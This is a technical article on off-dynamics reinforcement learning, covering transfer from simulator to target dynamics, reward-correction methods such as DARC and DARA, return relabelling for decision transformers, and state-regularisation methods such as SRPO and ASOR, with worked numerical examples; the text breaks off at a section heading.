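# Reinforcement learning under dynamics shift: reward modification, familiar-state constraints and domain adaptation

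## The problem: training in one environment and acting in another

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the control program of a robot, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. On a real machine the trials are slow and the errors expensive, so engineers usually let the agent practise first in another environment, most often a physics simulator. Researchers call the practice environment the source domain and the environment where the agent must finally act the target domain. No simulator matches reality exactly, and an agent that relies on some quirk of the simulator may fail outside it. Off-dynamics reinforcement learning addresses one part of this problem. It aims to learn good behaviour for the target domain from plenty of source experience and only a little target experience, when the two domains differ only in what happens after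 an action.

*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its name and provides an example. A simulated robot practises walking with every joint intact, but in the target domain one joint no longer works. A gait that pushes off from that joint earns high reward in practice but may make the robot fall in the target domain.

### States, policies and returns

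The usual model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) for each possible next state s′, a reward r(s, a), a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the walking robot, the state is a list of joint angles and velocities, the action is a list of motor torques, and the reward might be forward speed.

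A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and if no reward exceeds 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from s onwards under the policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards. Values depend on the dynamics, so leaning on the knee has a high value in the intact simulator, where the knee pushes back.

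Many methods for the damaged-robot problem build on soft actor-critic, an algorithm that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, describe in full. It maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

sum over time of r(s, a) + α × (entropy of π in state s)

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its choices, and the temperature α sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. As α goes to 0, the objective reduces to the ordinary one. One neural network, the critic, estimates Q by moving its output towards r + γV(s′), where V includes the entropy bonus. Another, the actor, shifts probability towards actions with high Q estimates.

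The bonus encourages the policy to keep several ways of walking that work about equally well, which helps when one of them needs a joint that turns out to be broken. Soft actor-critic is also "off-policy", meaning it can learn from stored transitions (state, action, reward, next state) that older versions of the policy collected. A researcher can therefore change a stored transition's reward, adjust its weight, discard it, or mix in transitions from another domain without changing the rest of the algorithm.

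### What differs between the domains

*ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for the field, defines the setting as two Markov decision processes with the same states, actions, rewards, discount factor and starting distribution. Only P differs, and that difference is the dynamics shift. The definition fits the damaged robot if the policy keeps sending a torque to the dead joint, because the command is still a legal action but has no effect.

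Real deployments differ from simulation in more than their dynamics. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists many differences that do belong to the dynamics. Simulators tend to treat limbs as perfectly rigid and motors as instantaneous, simplify friction and contact, and rarely model wear or the drop in a battery's voltage under load. But the list also includes sensor noise, and rewards that a simulator computes from exact collision data no real robot has. The off-dynamics setting leaves both out. The paper also distinguishes the reality gap, the difference between two environments, from the performance gap, the difference in one policy's return between them. A policy can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap if it does not depend on the things that differ.

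Experiments use a fairly settled stock of shifts, most of them changes to standard simulated robots.

| Shift | What differs in the target domain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | All friction components | 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times the source value (Lyu and colleagues) |
| Gravity | Strength, with direction unchanged | The same four multiples (Lyu and colleagues) |
| Joint range ("kinematic") | Some joints turn through a smaller angle | Thumb and index finger of a robot hand keep 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 of their range (Lyu and colleagues) |
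| Limb size ("morphology") | Size of limbs or torso | A four-legged "ant" with legs half the size (Lyu and colleagues) |
| Obstacles and layout | Walls or barriers | A barrier stops a "half cheetah" from running backwards (Eysenbach and colleagues) |
| Termination rule | What ends an episode | A humanoid's episode ends when it falls; in the source it always lasts 300 steps (Eysenbach and colleagues) |

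The termination rule belongs to P because ending an episode amounts to a transition into a state from which nothing further happens. Restricting a joint is the most common way to simulate damage. *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it to simulate partial joint failure, alongside changes in friction and body shape. In nearly all of this work, the "real" target is a second simulator. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that a physical robot may face several shifts at once, which their benchmark does not test.

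Experiments differ just as much in how the agent gets its data. Access to a domain is online if the agent can act there and collect new experience, and offline if it has only a fixed dataset. That makes four combinations:

- **Online source, online target:** a running simulator and a robot available for short trials. Lyu and colleagues allow a million steps in the source and 100,000 in the target.
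- **Offline source, online target:** logs from an older machine, say, and limited time on the new one.
- **Online source, offline target:** a running simulator and a small file of recordings from the robot.
- **Offline source, offline target:** two datasets and no further interaction. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works in this setting, with a target dataset much smaller than the source one.

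For an offline target, Lyu and colleagues supply 5,000 transitions in most tasks and 10,000 in mazes. They keep the datasets small because an ordinary offline algorithm could learn from a large target dataset alone, without the source. An offline source makes learning harder because its dataset may contain few transitions that could also occur in the target, and the agent cannot collect more.

### Measuring the mismatch

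Suppose the robot applies a torque to its knee. The knee moves with probability 0.9 in the source domain and 0.2 in the target domain, and otherwise it sticks.

The total variation distance between the two distributions is the share of probability on which they do not overlap. Here they overlap by 0.2 (moves) plus 0.1 (sticks), or 0.3, so the distance is 0.7. The distance also equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

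The density ratio of a transition is its probability in the target divided by its probability in the source, which is about 0.22 for a knee that moves and 8 for a knee that sticks. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from source to target is the average logarithm of the inverse ratio over transitions sampled from the source. Here it is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. KL divergence has no upper limit. If the target knee never moved, the divergence would be infinite, while total variation would rise only to 0.9. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is never more than the square root of half the KL divergence. In this example that bound is 0.76, and the actual total variation is 0.7.

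Importance weighting uses density ratios to correct for the mismatch. It multiplies each source transition's contribution to training by its ratio, so that the source data average out as target data would. In the knee example, 0.9 × 0.22 gives 0.2, and 0.1 × 8 gives 0.8. But one source transition in ten now carries four fifths of the weight, so a few samples can change the estimate a lot. Eysenbach and colleagues note that such weights are often numerically unstable, and weighting did poorly in their experiments. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering*, stabilised a weighted baseline by clipping every weight to between 0.0001 and 1. Clipping would cut the sticking knee's weight from 8 to 1, making sticking the minority outcome again in the weighted data.

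Weighting also requires every transition with non-zero probability in the target to have non-zero probability in the source, which Eysenbach and colleagues assume formally. If the knee sometimes sticks in the target but never in the simulator, the source data contains no examples of sticking to weight.

### How much return a mismatch can cost

Xu and colleagues prove a bound that connects single-step mismatch to return. Take any policy. Let R be the largest possible reward in one step, with no reward below 0, and let D be the total variation distance between source and target next states, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in the source domain. Then

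target return ≥ source return − 2γR/(1 − γ)² × D

The proof changes domains one step at a time. It compares running the policy for j steps in the source before switching to the target with running it for j + 1 steps before switching. The two runs differ in a single transition, so their returns differ only by the discounted gap between the target values of the next state the source produces and the next state the target produces. No value exceeds R/(1 − γ), so the average gap is at most 2D times that amount. Summing the discounted gaps over all steps contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

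Now put in ordinary numbers: γ = 0.99, R = 1 and D = 0.01, a mismatch of one percentage point per step. The factor in front of D is 2 × 0.99/0.0001 = 19,800, and the permitted loss is 198. The largest possible return is 100. Even for a policy that is perfect in the source, the bound guarantees a target return of no less than −98, in a problem where returns cannot fall below zero. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, D would have to be about 0.0005. (These figures are for plain discounted sums. Xu and colleagues define performance as a per-step average, but the factor they prove belongs to the sum. For the average the permitted loss is 1.98 out of a possible 1, which is just as empty.)

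Better algebra gives only a limited improvement. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) studies a closely related bound that requires the mismatch to be small at every state, not just on average. With a total variation of 0.01 everywhere, the original lemma allows a loss of 99. The paper lowers this to about 49.7 and proves that no further improvement is possible by constructing two environments whose returns differ by exactly that much. The first gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The second is the same, except that each step has a 1% chance of moving permanently to a state with no reward, as when a robot falls over and cannot get up. This chance of falling reduces the robot's return by about half.

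A mismatch of the same size can also be harmless, if it only changes which of two equally good footholds the robot lands on. Total variation is the same in both cases, so Xu and colleagues also prove a bound based on the value of the next states. The problem is worse in physics simulators. When both domains are deterministic, a difference of a hundredth of a millimetre in the next state gives a total variation of 1 and an infinite KL divergence. Eysenbach and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that the source dynamics must be random enough, which may require adding noise.

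So the bound will rarely certify that a particular policy is safe to deploy, but it does show that D is the quantity to reduce. D is an average over the policy's behavior, so changing the policy can reduce it even though the target's physics are fixed. For example, a gait that never loads the bad knee has a D near zero even on a badly damaged robot.

### Adjusting the simulator instead

Two older approaches adjust the simulator. System identification tunes the simulator's parameters, such as masses or friction, until its behaviour matches measurements from the target. Domain randomisation trains one policy across many simulators with randomly drawn parameters. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the aim as having the real world fall somewhere inside the training range. Both approaches need a simulator with adjustable parameters, and randomisation also needs someone to choose which parameters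 to vary and how widely.

Where those conditions hold, measurement can work very well. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) trained policies for a simulated pendulum whose mass and length they hid from the learner. Returns in this task are negative, and closer to zero is better. A policy trained on the wrong initial guess scored −771. Ten short measurement runs with random torques raised the score to −344. Randomising both parameters over their whole plausible range, with no measurement, gave only −749, even though the range contained the true values, because a single policy that has to work for every pendulum is mediocre on any one of them. *Phys2Real* (2025) reports the same tendency towards averaged behaviour in robot manipulation.

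Rizvi and Tomar caution against generalising this result too far, because their simulator used the right equations and lacked only two numbers. When a simulator uses the wrong equations, for instance by treating a flexible body as rigid, no setting of its parameters will reproduce the target, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that identification may be ineffective. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomisation to be more useful in that case, but did not test it.

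For the damaged robot, either approach can succeed if the simulator has a setting for that joint's range and someone thought to include it. An engineer who has only a fixed file of source transitions, or a simulator that does not expose its parameters, can use neither approach. The methods that Lyu and colleagues group as "dynamics-aware" work within these limits by leaving the source environment's parameters as they are and changing how the learner uses the transitions.

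## Penalising the reward for transitions the target would not produce

Suppose the simulator subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the robot pushes off from its damaged knee. The agent will look for a gait that does not rely on that knee, and that gait should also work on the real robot. The engineer does not have to model the damage, or even know which joint has failed, as long as the size of the penalty can be estimated from data.

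This approach is practical because it changes only the reward in each stored transition and requires some transitions from the target, but no rewards. The best-known version, Eysenbach and colleagues' DARC (domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers), derives its penalty from a single objective. Under certain conditions, the resulting policy provably comes close to the best one for the target.

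### Where the correction comes from

DARC treats learning as a matter of bringing one probability distribution close to another. Both are distributions over trajectories, where a trajectory τ is one complete run of states and actions. The first describes ideal runs in the target domain:

p(τ) ∝ p₁(s₁) × ∏ p_target(s′ | s, a) × exp(Σ r(s, a))

Here p₁ is the distribution of starting states, and the product and the sum run over all steps. The product makes a run improbable if the target's physics rarely produce it. The exponential makes runs with more reward more probable. When two runs are equally likely under the target's physics, an extra unit of reward makes one about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

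The second distribution describes the runs that the agent produces while practising in the source:

q(τ) = p₁(s₁) × ∏ p_source(s′ | s, a) × π(a | s)

The agent controls only the policy π, so DARC looks for the π that minimises KL(q ‖ p), the average of log q(τ) − log p(τ) over runs τ drawn from q. This is the reverse KL divergence. It suits the problem because runs drawn from q are source runs, which are easy to collect.

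Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the starting-state terms cancel:

KL(q ‖ p) = −(average over q) Σ [ r − log π + log p_target − log p_source ] + constant

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the first two terms are the objective of soft actor-critic with the temperature α set to 1. The remaining two terms are new, and they form the reward correction:

Δr(s, a, s′) = log p_target(s′ | s, a) − log p_source(s′ | s, a)

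The agent therefore minimises the divergence by running soft actor-critic in the source domain with r + Δr as the reward instead of r. Δr is zero for transitions that are equally likely in both domains and negative for those that are more likely in the source than in the target.

Δr is the logarithm of the density ratio, so it can also be positive. Take the knee that moves with probability 0.9 in the source and 0.2 in the target. A moving knee costs the agent ln(0.2/0.9), a fine of 1.50. A sticking knee earns ln(0.8/0.1), a bonus of 2.08. But the source knee sticks only one time in ten, and the average over source transitions is 0.9 × (−1.50) + 0.1 × 2.08, or about −1.15. This is the KL divergence for the knee with its sign reversed, and the same holds for any state and action:

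average of Δr over next states from the source = −KL(p_source ‖ p_target) ≤ 0

On average, the correction therefore never increases an action's reward, and it leaves the reward unchanged when the two domains respond to the action identically. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy that keeps its average penalty small also keeps D small, where D is the average mismatch that governs the loss of return.

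In the knee example, the two importance weights differ by a factor of 36, while the two corrections differ by 3.6 units of reward. The weighting baseline that did poorly in the DARC experiments took its weights from exp(Δr), so it had the same kind of information about the mismatch as DARC but used it for weighting instead of correcting the reward.

### Estimating the correction with two classifiers

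In practice the learner knows neither p_target nor p_source, and fitting a model of each is hard when it must predict the next state of a robot with a hundred state variables. DARC instead trains domain classifiers, which only have to predict whether a transition came from the source or the target.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a transition (s, a, s′) came from the target are

p(target | s, a, s′) / p(source | s, a, s′) = [p_target(s′ | s, a) / p_source(s′ | s, a)] × [p(target | s, a) / p(source | s, a)]

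The first factor on the right is the density ratio. The second is the odds before anyone looks at the next state, and it reflects only how often each domain's data contain that state and action. A second classifier, which receives s and a but not s′, estimates it. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

Δr = (log-odds of target given s, a, s′) − (log-odds of target given s, a)

Suppose the data contain 400 source visits and 100 target visits to some state and action. A particular next state follows with probability 0.9 in the source and 0.09 in the target, so it appears 360 times in the source data and 9 times in the target data. A perfect classifier that receives the state, action and next state gives log-odds of ln(9/360) = −3.69. One that receives only the state and action gives ln(100/400) = −1.39. The difference is −2.30, which is ln(0.09/0.9), the correct value of Δr. Without the second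 classifier, the penalty would be 3.69, and more than a third of it would reflect how seldom the target data include this state and action, regardless of whether the dynamics differ. Eysenbach and colleagues found that DARC did considerably worse with one classifier.

At each iteration, the agent acts in the source and, usually once every ten source steps, takes a step in the target. The algorithm stores source and target transitions separately and trains both classifiers on samples from both stores. Soft actor-critic trains only on source transitions, with the corrected rewards, so target data affect the policy only through the classifiers. Eysenbach and colleagues omitted the correction for about the first 100,000 steps, which made training slightly more stable.

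During that warm-up on plain reward, the average Δr fell steadily for a robot arm with one joint that fails in the target, because the agent was learning to rely on that joint. Once the correction was added to the reward, the average rose again, reaching zero after about a million steps. By then the classifiers could no longer distinguish the arm's practice movements from movements in the target.

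### The guarantee and its conditions

DARC's theory requires the same support condition as importance weighting, namely that the source can produce every transition that the target can. Otherwise, the best behaviour in the target might depend on a transition that the agent never encounters in training. The source may also allow any transitions that the target forbids, because the penalty discourages the agent from relying on them.

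Under this condition and one more, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that

target return of DARC's policy ≥ best target return − 4 R_max √(ε/2)

Returns here include the entropy bonus, R_max is the largest return of any trajectory, and ε is a cap on the KL divergence between source and target dynamics, summed over a whole episode. The proof has three steps:

1. Maximising r + Δr in the source gives the same policy as maximising plain reward and entropy among only those policies whose summed divergence stays below some ε.
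2. For every policy in that set, source and target returns differ by at most 2 R_max √(ε/2), by Pinsker's inequality.
3. If the best target policy belongs to the set, DARC's policy does at least as well as it in the source. Moving both policies to the target can cost DARC's policy that amount and gain the other one the same amount, hence the factor of 4.

The paper's version of the additional condition, the "if" in the third step, is too weak. It requires only that the best target policy earn a similar return in both domains. A policy can do that through quite different transitions, in which case its divergence is large and it lies outside the set. The proof needs a limit on the divergence itself. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Dynamics-Aware Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) states the condition this way for its extension of the method.

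That cap has to be very tight. With ε = 0.01, the permitted loss is 28% of R_max. At ε = 0.125 it equals R_max, which makes the guarantee vacuous if returns cannot be negative. The 1.15 from a single use of the knee in the example above is about nine times that value of ε. So the theorem covers cases where the best target behaviour largely avoids the difference between the domains. A dead joint can be such a case, since a gait can avoid using it, but a change in gravity is a poor fit because it alters nearly every transition. The condition can also fail outright when the source is the more restricted domain, a problem discussed in a later section.

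Eysenbach and colleagues name too little randomness in the source as the main limitation. If both domains are deterministic, for example, the exact correction for a source transition is either zero or minus infinity. They suggest adding noise or combining several source environments. Their classifiers already receive noisy inputs to guard against overfitting, and this noise also blurs next states that would otherwise never coincide.

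### DARC's experiments

The simplest test is a gridworld in which the agent must get from the top left corner to the bottom left. The target has an obstacle on the direct route, and the source does not. Ordinary training in the source produces a policy that heads straight for the goal and fails in the target. With the reward correction, an agent trained in the same source learns to go around the place where the target has its obstacle.

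An archery task, in which an archer chooses an angle and shoots at a mark 70 metres away, shows the correction's effect and its limits. The source is an outdoor range where wind carries the arrow about a metre to the right on average, and the target is an indoor range with no wind. The best angle is −0.8 degrees (slightly left) outdoors and 0 indoors. Eysenbach and colleagues trained the classifiers on 10,000 shots from each range and computed the corrected reward for outdoor shots. The angle that maximised this reward did badly outdoors and well indoors, as intended.

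To get this result, however, they had to combine the rewards at each angle in an unusual way, by taking the logarithm of the average of exp(r + Δr). They report that a plain average gave nothing meaningful, and the reason follows from their formulas. The wind has the same distribution at every angle, so the KL divergence between the ranges is also the same, about 9.4. A plain average, which the DARC objective uses, therefore subtracts 9.4 everywhere and leaves the best angle at −0.8. The logarithmic version exactly equals the corresponding quantity for the target, while the plain average is only a lower bound on it and is too loose to help in this task.

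Beyond the archery example too, a penalty can change the agent's behaviour only if some of its options involve less mismatch than others. Eysenbach and colleagues likewise found in practice that DARC worked best on tasks that the agent could complete in many ways in the source, when only some of those ways failed in the target.

Their four main tasks are of this kind. In three of them, one joint of a simulated robot (a seven-jointed arm, a half cheetah or an ant) receives no torque in the target. Eysenbach and colleagues chose the joint whose loss most harmed a policy trained in the source. In the fourth, the half cheetah earns reward for speed in either direction and running backwards is easier, but the target has a wall three metres behind it. Only the target can produce a bounce off the wall, so this task violates the support condition, but DARC still succeeded on it.

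The experiments compared DARC with eight alternatives, including training only in the source, training only in the target, fine-tuning, importance weighting, and two methods that learn a model of the target's dynamics. Training only in the source did much worse than training only in the target on all four tasks. DARC matched or beat the final performance of training only in the target on three of the four, with a fifth to a tenth as much target experience.

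Simpler methods matched DARC on the easier tasks. Fine-tuning did so on the broken arm and the broken half cheetah, and training directly in the target with ten times as many gradient steps per transition did so on the arm. Both model-learning methods did well on those two robots and poorly on the ant, which has 111 state variables. DARC's advantage is therefore clearest on the ant and on the cheetah with the wall. Each result comes from three training runs.

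The last experiment used the humanoid whose episodes end at a fall only in the target. The task reward was zero, so the correction was the agent's only reward. Episodes in the target never continue after a fall, so the correction penalised falling and carrying on, and the humanoid learned to stay on its feet for nearly the whole episode. Agents trained on the zero reward alone fell immediately.

### Earlier reward modifications and the role of the action

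Methods before DARC also changed the objective so that behaviour would transfer. Eysenbach and colleagues credit Koos, Mouret and Doncieux, who did this in evolutionary robotics in 2012 with their "transferability approach". The closest predecessor is *Mutual Alignment Transfer Learning* (MATL), by Wulfmeier, Posner and Abbeel (2017).

MATL trains two agents at once, one in the simulator and one on the robot. A discriminator network, similar to DARC's classifiers, takes short sequences of states and predicts which agent produced them. Each agent earns its ordinary task reward, plus extra reward when its states look like the other agent's. Because simulation is fast, the simulator agent gets many additional updates on task reward alone, so the robot agent is in effect guided by a more experienced agent.

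This guidance is most useful when the target offers little reward. In one test, a simulated one-legged hopper's only reward signal in the target was a penalty for falling, which made standing still the safest policy. The hopper moved very little when trained on that penalty alone, and only slightly more with a fine-tuned simulator policy. It travelled further with every version of MATL. In another test, Wulfmeier and colleagues transferred policies between two physics engines that model contact differently. MATL sped up learning, but fine-tuning did worse than starting from scratch because the policy had adapted too closely to the first engine.

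These tests all used a second simulator as the "robot". The method also needed careful tuning. The extra reward needed a larger weight in the hopper test than in most others, and transfer between engines did not improve until Wulfmeier and colleagues changed the discriminator's loss function.

The most important difference between MATL and DARC turned out to be that MATL's discriminator never receives the action. Eysenbach and colleagues built a gridworld to isolate the effect of this difference. In one cell, "up" and "down" have opposite effects in the two domains, and the data come from a policy that picks actions at random. The agent therefore leaves that cell upwards and downwards equally often in both domains, so a discriminator that receives only states cannot tell them apart. A classifier that also receives the action can. DARC succeeded in 80% of trials and MATL in none. The gridworld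 was designed as an extreme case, but DARC also beat MATL on all four robot tasks.

### Skills without a task reward

Liu and colleagues, whose stricter form of the near-optimality condition appears above, extended the correction to unsupervised skill learning, in which an agent explores without a task and learns a set of distinct behaviours that it can use for later tasks. A skill that relies on a quirk of the simulator is useless on the robot, so the same penalty applies.

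Their method, DARS, alternates between two stages. In the first, an exploring policy receives a random code and learns to behave distinctively enough for a discriminator to recover the code from the states it visits. In the second, these behaviours become goals for another policy, whose reward combines the discriminator's log-probability for the right code with β times the correction Δr from a pair of domain classifiers. If a known task reward replaces the log-probability and β = 1, the method reduces to DARC. Liu and colleagues set β to 10, which gives the agent a much stronger incentive to avoid mismatched transitions.

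DARS was tested on a physical four-legged robot with a disabled left hind leg, after training in a simulator where the leg worked. The times below cover interaction with the real robot, including manual resets.

| Training method | Moving forward and backward | Keeping balance |
|---|---|---|
| Only on the real robot | more than 6 hours | more than 6 hours |
| Simulator, then fine-tuning | more than 6 hours | 4 hours |
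| DARS | 3 hours | 1 hour |

Few results in this field come from hardware, and here the saving was at least half in both tasks. The hardware result also fits the pattern of the simulated experiments, because a robot with a dead leg still has several ways to move without it.

### Correcting a fixed dataset

DARC needs a running simulator and some interaction with the target domain. *DARA* (dynamics-aware reward augmentation; Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2022) adapts it to the case where both domains supply only recorded data. It first trains the two classifiers on the source and target datasets. It then makes one pass through the source dataset, replacing each reward r with r + ηΔr, where η sets the strength of the correction. Finally, it trains any existing offline algorithm on the pooled datasets.

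Moving to fixed data removes one of the correction's advantages. An online agent can respond to a penalty by trying a different gait and recording what happens. An offline learner can only choose among behaviours already in the data, so if every source run uses the bad knee, the penalties lower the reward of every run without revealing an alternative.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated walkers from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. For the source data, they changed the robot's body mass or added noise to its joints. They kept only 10% of the target data and tested whether a full-sized source dataset could make up for the missing 90%. The table gives normalized scores for the change in body mass, using conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline algorithm that keeps its value estimates low for actions missing from the dataset. "Medium" data come from a half-trained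 policy, "medium-replay" data from all of training up to that point, and "medium-expert" data from a mixture of half-trained and expert policies.

| Robot and data | All target data | 10% of target data | 10% plus source, plain mixing | 10% plus source, DARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 58.0 | 43.0 | 44.9 | 59.3 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 48.6 | 9.6 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 98.7 | 59.7 | 53.6 | 99.7 |
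| Walker, medium | 79.2 | 42.9 | 80.0 | 81.7 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 26.7 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 111.0 | 49.5 | 63.5 | 93.3 |

On the hopper's medium and medium-expert data, DARA made up for all the performance lost by having less target data. On the walker's medium data, mixing in source data without the reward correction was already enough to do this, and the correction added little. On medium-replay data, adding source data lowered performance with or without the correction. This failure is partly due to CQL. With another offline algorithm, BCQ, DARA scored 32.8 on the hopper's medium-replay data, against 33.1 for the full target dataset. Across all the experiments, DARA beat fine-tuning in 67 comparisons and lost in 13.

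Liu and colleagues also tried DARA on a real four-legged robot that had to cross stairs. The robot could not measure its own position, so its recordings contained no rewards and could not be used for fine-tuning. DARA could still use them because it needs only the transitions. Policies trained with DARA's correction covered 22% to 59% more ground per episode than policies trained on the same simulator data without it.

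In *Return Augmented Decision Transformer for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) replicated the simulation experiment and found much smaller gains. They noticed that the original 10% sample was the last tenth of each target dataset. In medium-replay data, the policy improves as recording goes on, so the last tenth is better than the rest. They sampled evenly instead and reran the comparison with the original source datasets. With CQL, the correction usually changed the score by less than two points. On the hopper's medium-expert data with changed body mass, the score rose from 70.5 to 72.1, compared with a rise from 53.6 to 99.7 in the original experiment. On the equivalent walker data, it fell from 107.2 to 105.4.

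The biased sample explains little of this, since Wang and colleagues describe the bias only for medium-replay data. The more visible change is that the baseline, plain mixing, scored far higher in the second set of experiments, leaving less room for any correction to improve the score. The large gains in the table therefore depend at least partly on how well the uncorrected algorithm performed.

### Correcting returns instead of rewards

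Wang and colleagues carried out that replication while working to extend reward correction to decision transformers. A decision transformer is a sequence model, like those behind language models. It learns from recorded runs to predict the next action from the states so far and the total reward the run went on to collect. To use it, an engineer specifies a high total reward, and the model produces the actions that usually precede one. It has no critic and does not estimate values.

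DARC's derivation does not carry over directly to a decision transformer. The derivation uses a single desired distribution, that of the best runs in the target, whereas a decision transformer contains a different policy for every return a user might request. The main difficulty is that source runs are labelled with the returns they earned in the source. A run that earned 80 there might have earned 60 in the target, so a model trained on the label "80" will learn the wrong actions for a request of 80.

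Wang and colleagues therefore correct the label, in two versions of a method called REAG. The first adds up DARA's corrected rewards along the run. The second ignores individual transitions and matches the distribution of returns. For each state and action it estimates the mean μ and the spread σ of future returns in each domain, then converts a source return g into

(g − μ_source) / σ_source × σ_target + μ_target

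Suppose the source mean is 70 with a spread of 10, and the target mean is 50 with a spread of 12. A source run that collected 80 is one spread above the source mean, so it gets the label 62, which is one spread above the target mean. The means come from two CQL critics, one trained on each dataset, and the spreads measure how much each critic's estimates vary across actions. Limits on the ratio of the spreads keep a poor estimate from producing absurd labels.

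The journal version (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) covers three transformer designs on the same three robots, with three kinds of data and two kinds of shift, for a total of 54 combinations. Matching the returns did better than plain mixing in 42 of them, and summing the corrected rewards did so in 33, though many of the differences were small.

The two versions differ most where the reward-based one fails. On the hopper's medium-expert data with changed body mass, the basic decision transformer scored 33.6 with plain mixing, 33.6 with summed corrected rewards and 52.9 with matched returns. With joint noise and medium-replay data, summing corrected rewards lowered the score of the strongest of the three designs from 93.7 to 51.5, while matching returns left it at 93.4.

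## Keeping the agent in familiar states

A robot with a disabled knee needs different motor torques from an intact one. But a good gait on either robot keeps the torso upright and moving forwards, so the two should pass through many of the same postures. Unlike reward correction, which depends on the transitions the target can produce, the methods in this section depend on the states the agent visits.

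"Familiar" has two meanings in this research. It can mean states that good policies visit under all the dynamics considered, which researchers use to learn from data collected in several environments. It can also mean states that the training data cover. Researchers keep the agent in those states, or return it to them, because its policy hasn't been trained anywhere else. The two sets can differ greatly. For example, recordings of a clumsy robot include many states in which it is falling over, which good policies would rarely visit.

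### States that good policies share

A policy tuned to one environment often does worse in another. *State Regularized Policy Optimization on Data with Dynamics Shift* (Xue, Cai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of soft actor-critic on the simulated hopper, where the return was 3,820 with the standard body and 2,274 with 70% of the body mass. The usual remedy is a context encoder, a network that infers the agent's kind of environment so that the policy can adjust. But these algorithms separate the data by environment, so data from the standard hopper isn't used to train a policy for the light one.

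State regularised policy optimisation (SRPO) shares data between environments, on the assumption that their best policies visit similar states. It trains a discriminator network to recognise states that good policies visit, and adds a reward for visiting them. Samples from the best policy are not available during training, so SRPO uses states with above-average estimated value instead. The rest of the learning algorithm stays the same, so SRPO can be added to an existing context-based method.

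The discriminator receives only the state, not the action, because good policies are expected to need different actions under different dynamics. In MATL, leaving out the action was a weakness.

The theory behind SRPO assumes equal state accessibility, which means that if the agent can move from state s to state s′ in one step in one environment, it can do so in all the others, though perhaps through a different action. Suppose the best policy for the light hopper moves it through postures A, B and C. The heavy hopper can follow the same sequence by using more torque. If the reward depends only on the postures, the sequence earns the same reward on both robots. No other sequence can earn the heavy hopper more, because the light hopper could have followed it too, so the best policies for both robots visit the same states.

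### When a good state is out of reach

*Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Xue, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with SRPO, later showed how this assumption can fail. Its example is a gridworld in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The agent receives a reward of −0.02 for each step and 1 for reaching the goal, and stepping into lava ends the episode. One block of lava stays in row 1, and the other appears in row 2, 3, 4 or 5. The state consists of the agent's row, its column, and whether lava is one step away.

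When the movable block is in row 2, the best path goes through row 3, column 3, with no lava nearby. When the block is in row 4, the best policy cannot visit that state, so a reward for visiting it would be misleading. Similarly, a car can cross a junction safely at high speed when the road is quiet, but in dense traffic no policy can reach the state "fast and safe".

In the gridworld, SRPO only slightly improved proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used online algorithm. With or without SRPO, the agent did badly when the lava was in row 5, because it treated two cells in that row as good places to be.

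Xue and colleagues' replacement, accessible state oriented regularisation (ASOR), uses only globally accessible states. A state is globally accessible if, under each of the dynamics considered, at least one policy reaches it with non-zero probability. ASOR then solves a constrained problem:

maximise the expected return over all dynamics, subject to

distance(states π visits under P, accessible states the best policy visits under P₀) < ε for every P

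P₀ can be any one of the environments. Because the main objective is still return, the method does not need the expert data that pure imitation requires.

In practice the constraint becomes a term in the reward:

r(s, a, s′) + λ log ω(s)

Here ω(s) is a discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, that s is a good and accessible state. Its logarithm is never positive, so the term acts as a penalty. With λ = 0.3, the penalty is 0.03 for a state with ω = 0.9 and 0.9 for a state with ω = 0.05.

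The discriminator needs examples of good, accessible states, but none are labelled in advance. ASOR uses states with both a high estimated value and a high visit count as positive examples, and all others as negative examples. Exact counts are of little use when joint angles vary continuously, so ASOR trains several models to predict the next state and treats strong disagreement among them as a sign that the data contain few similar states. Visit frequency is only a rough measure of accessibility, because a state can be common in data pooled from three environments if the agent reaches it easily in two of them, even if it never does in the third.

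### A bound that is linear in the horizon

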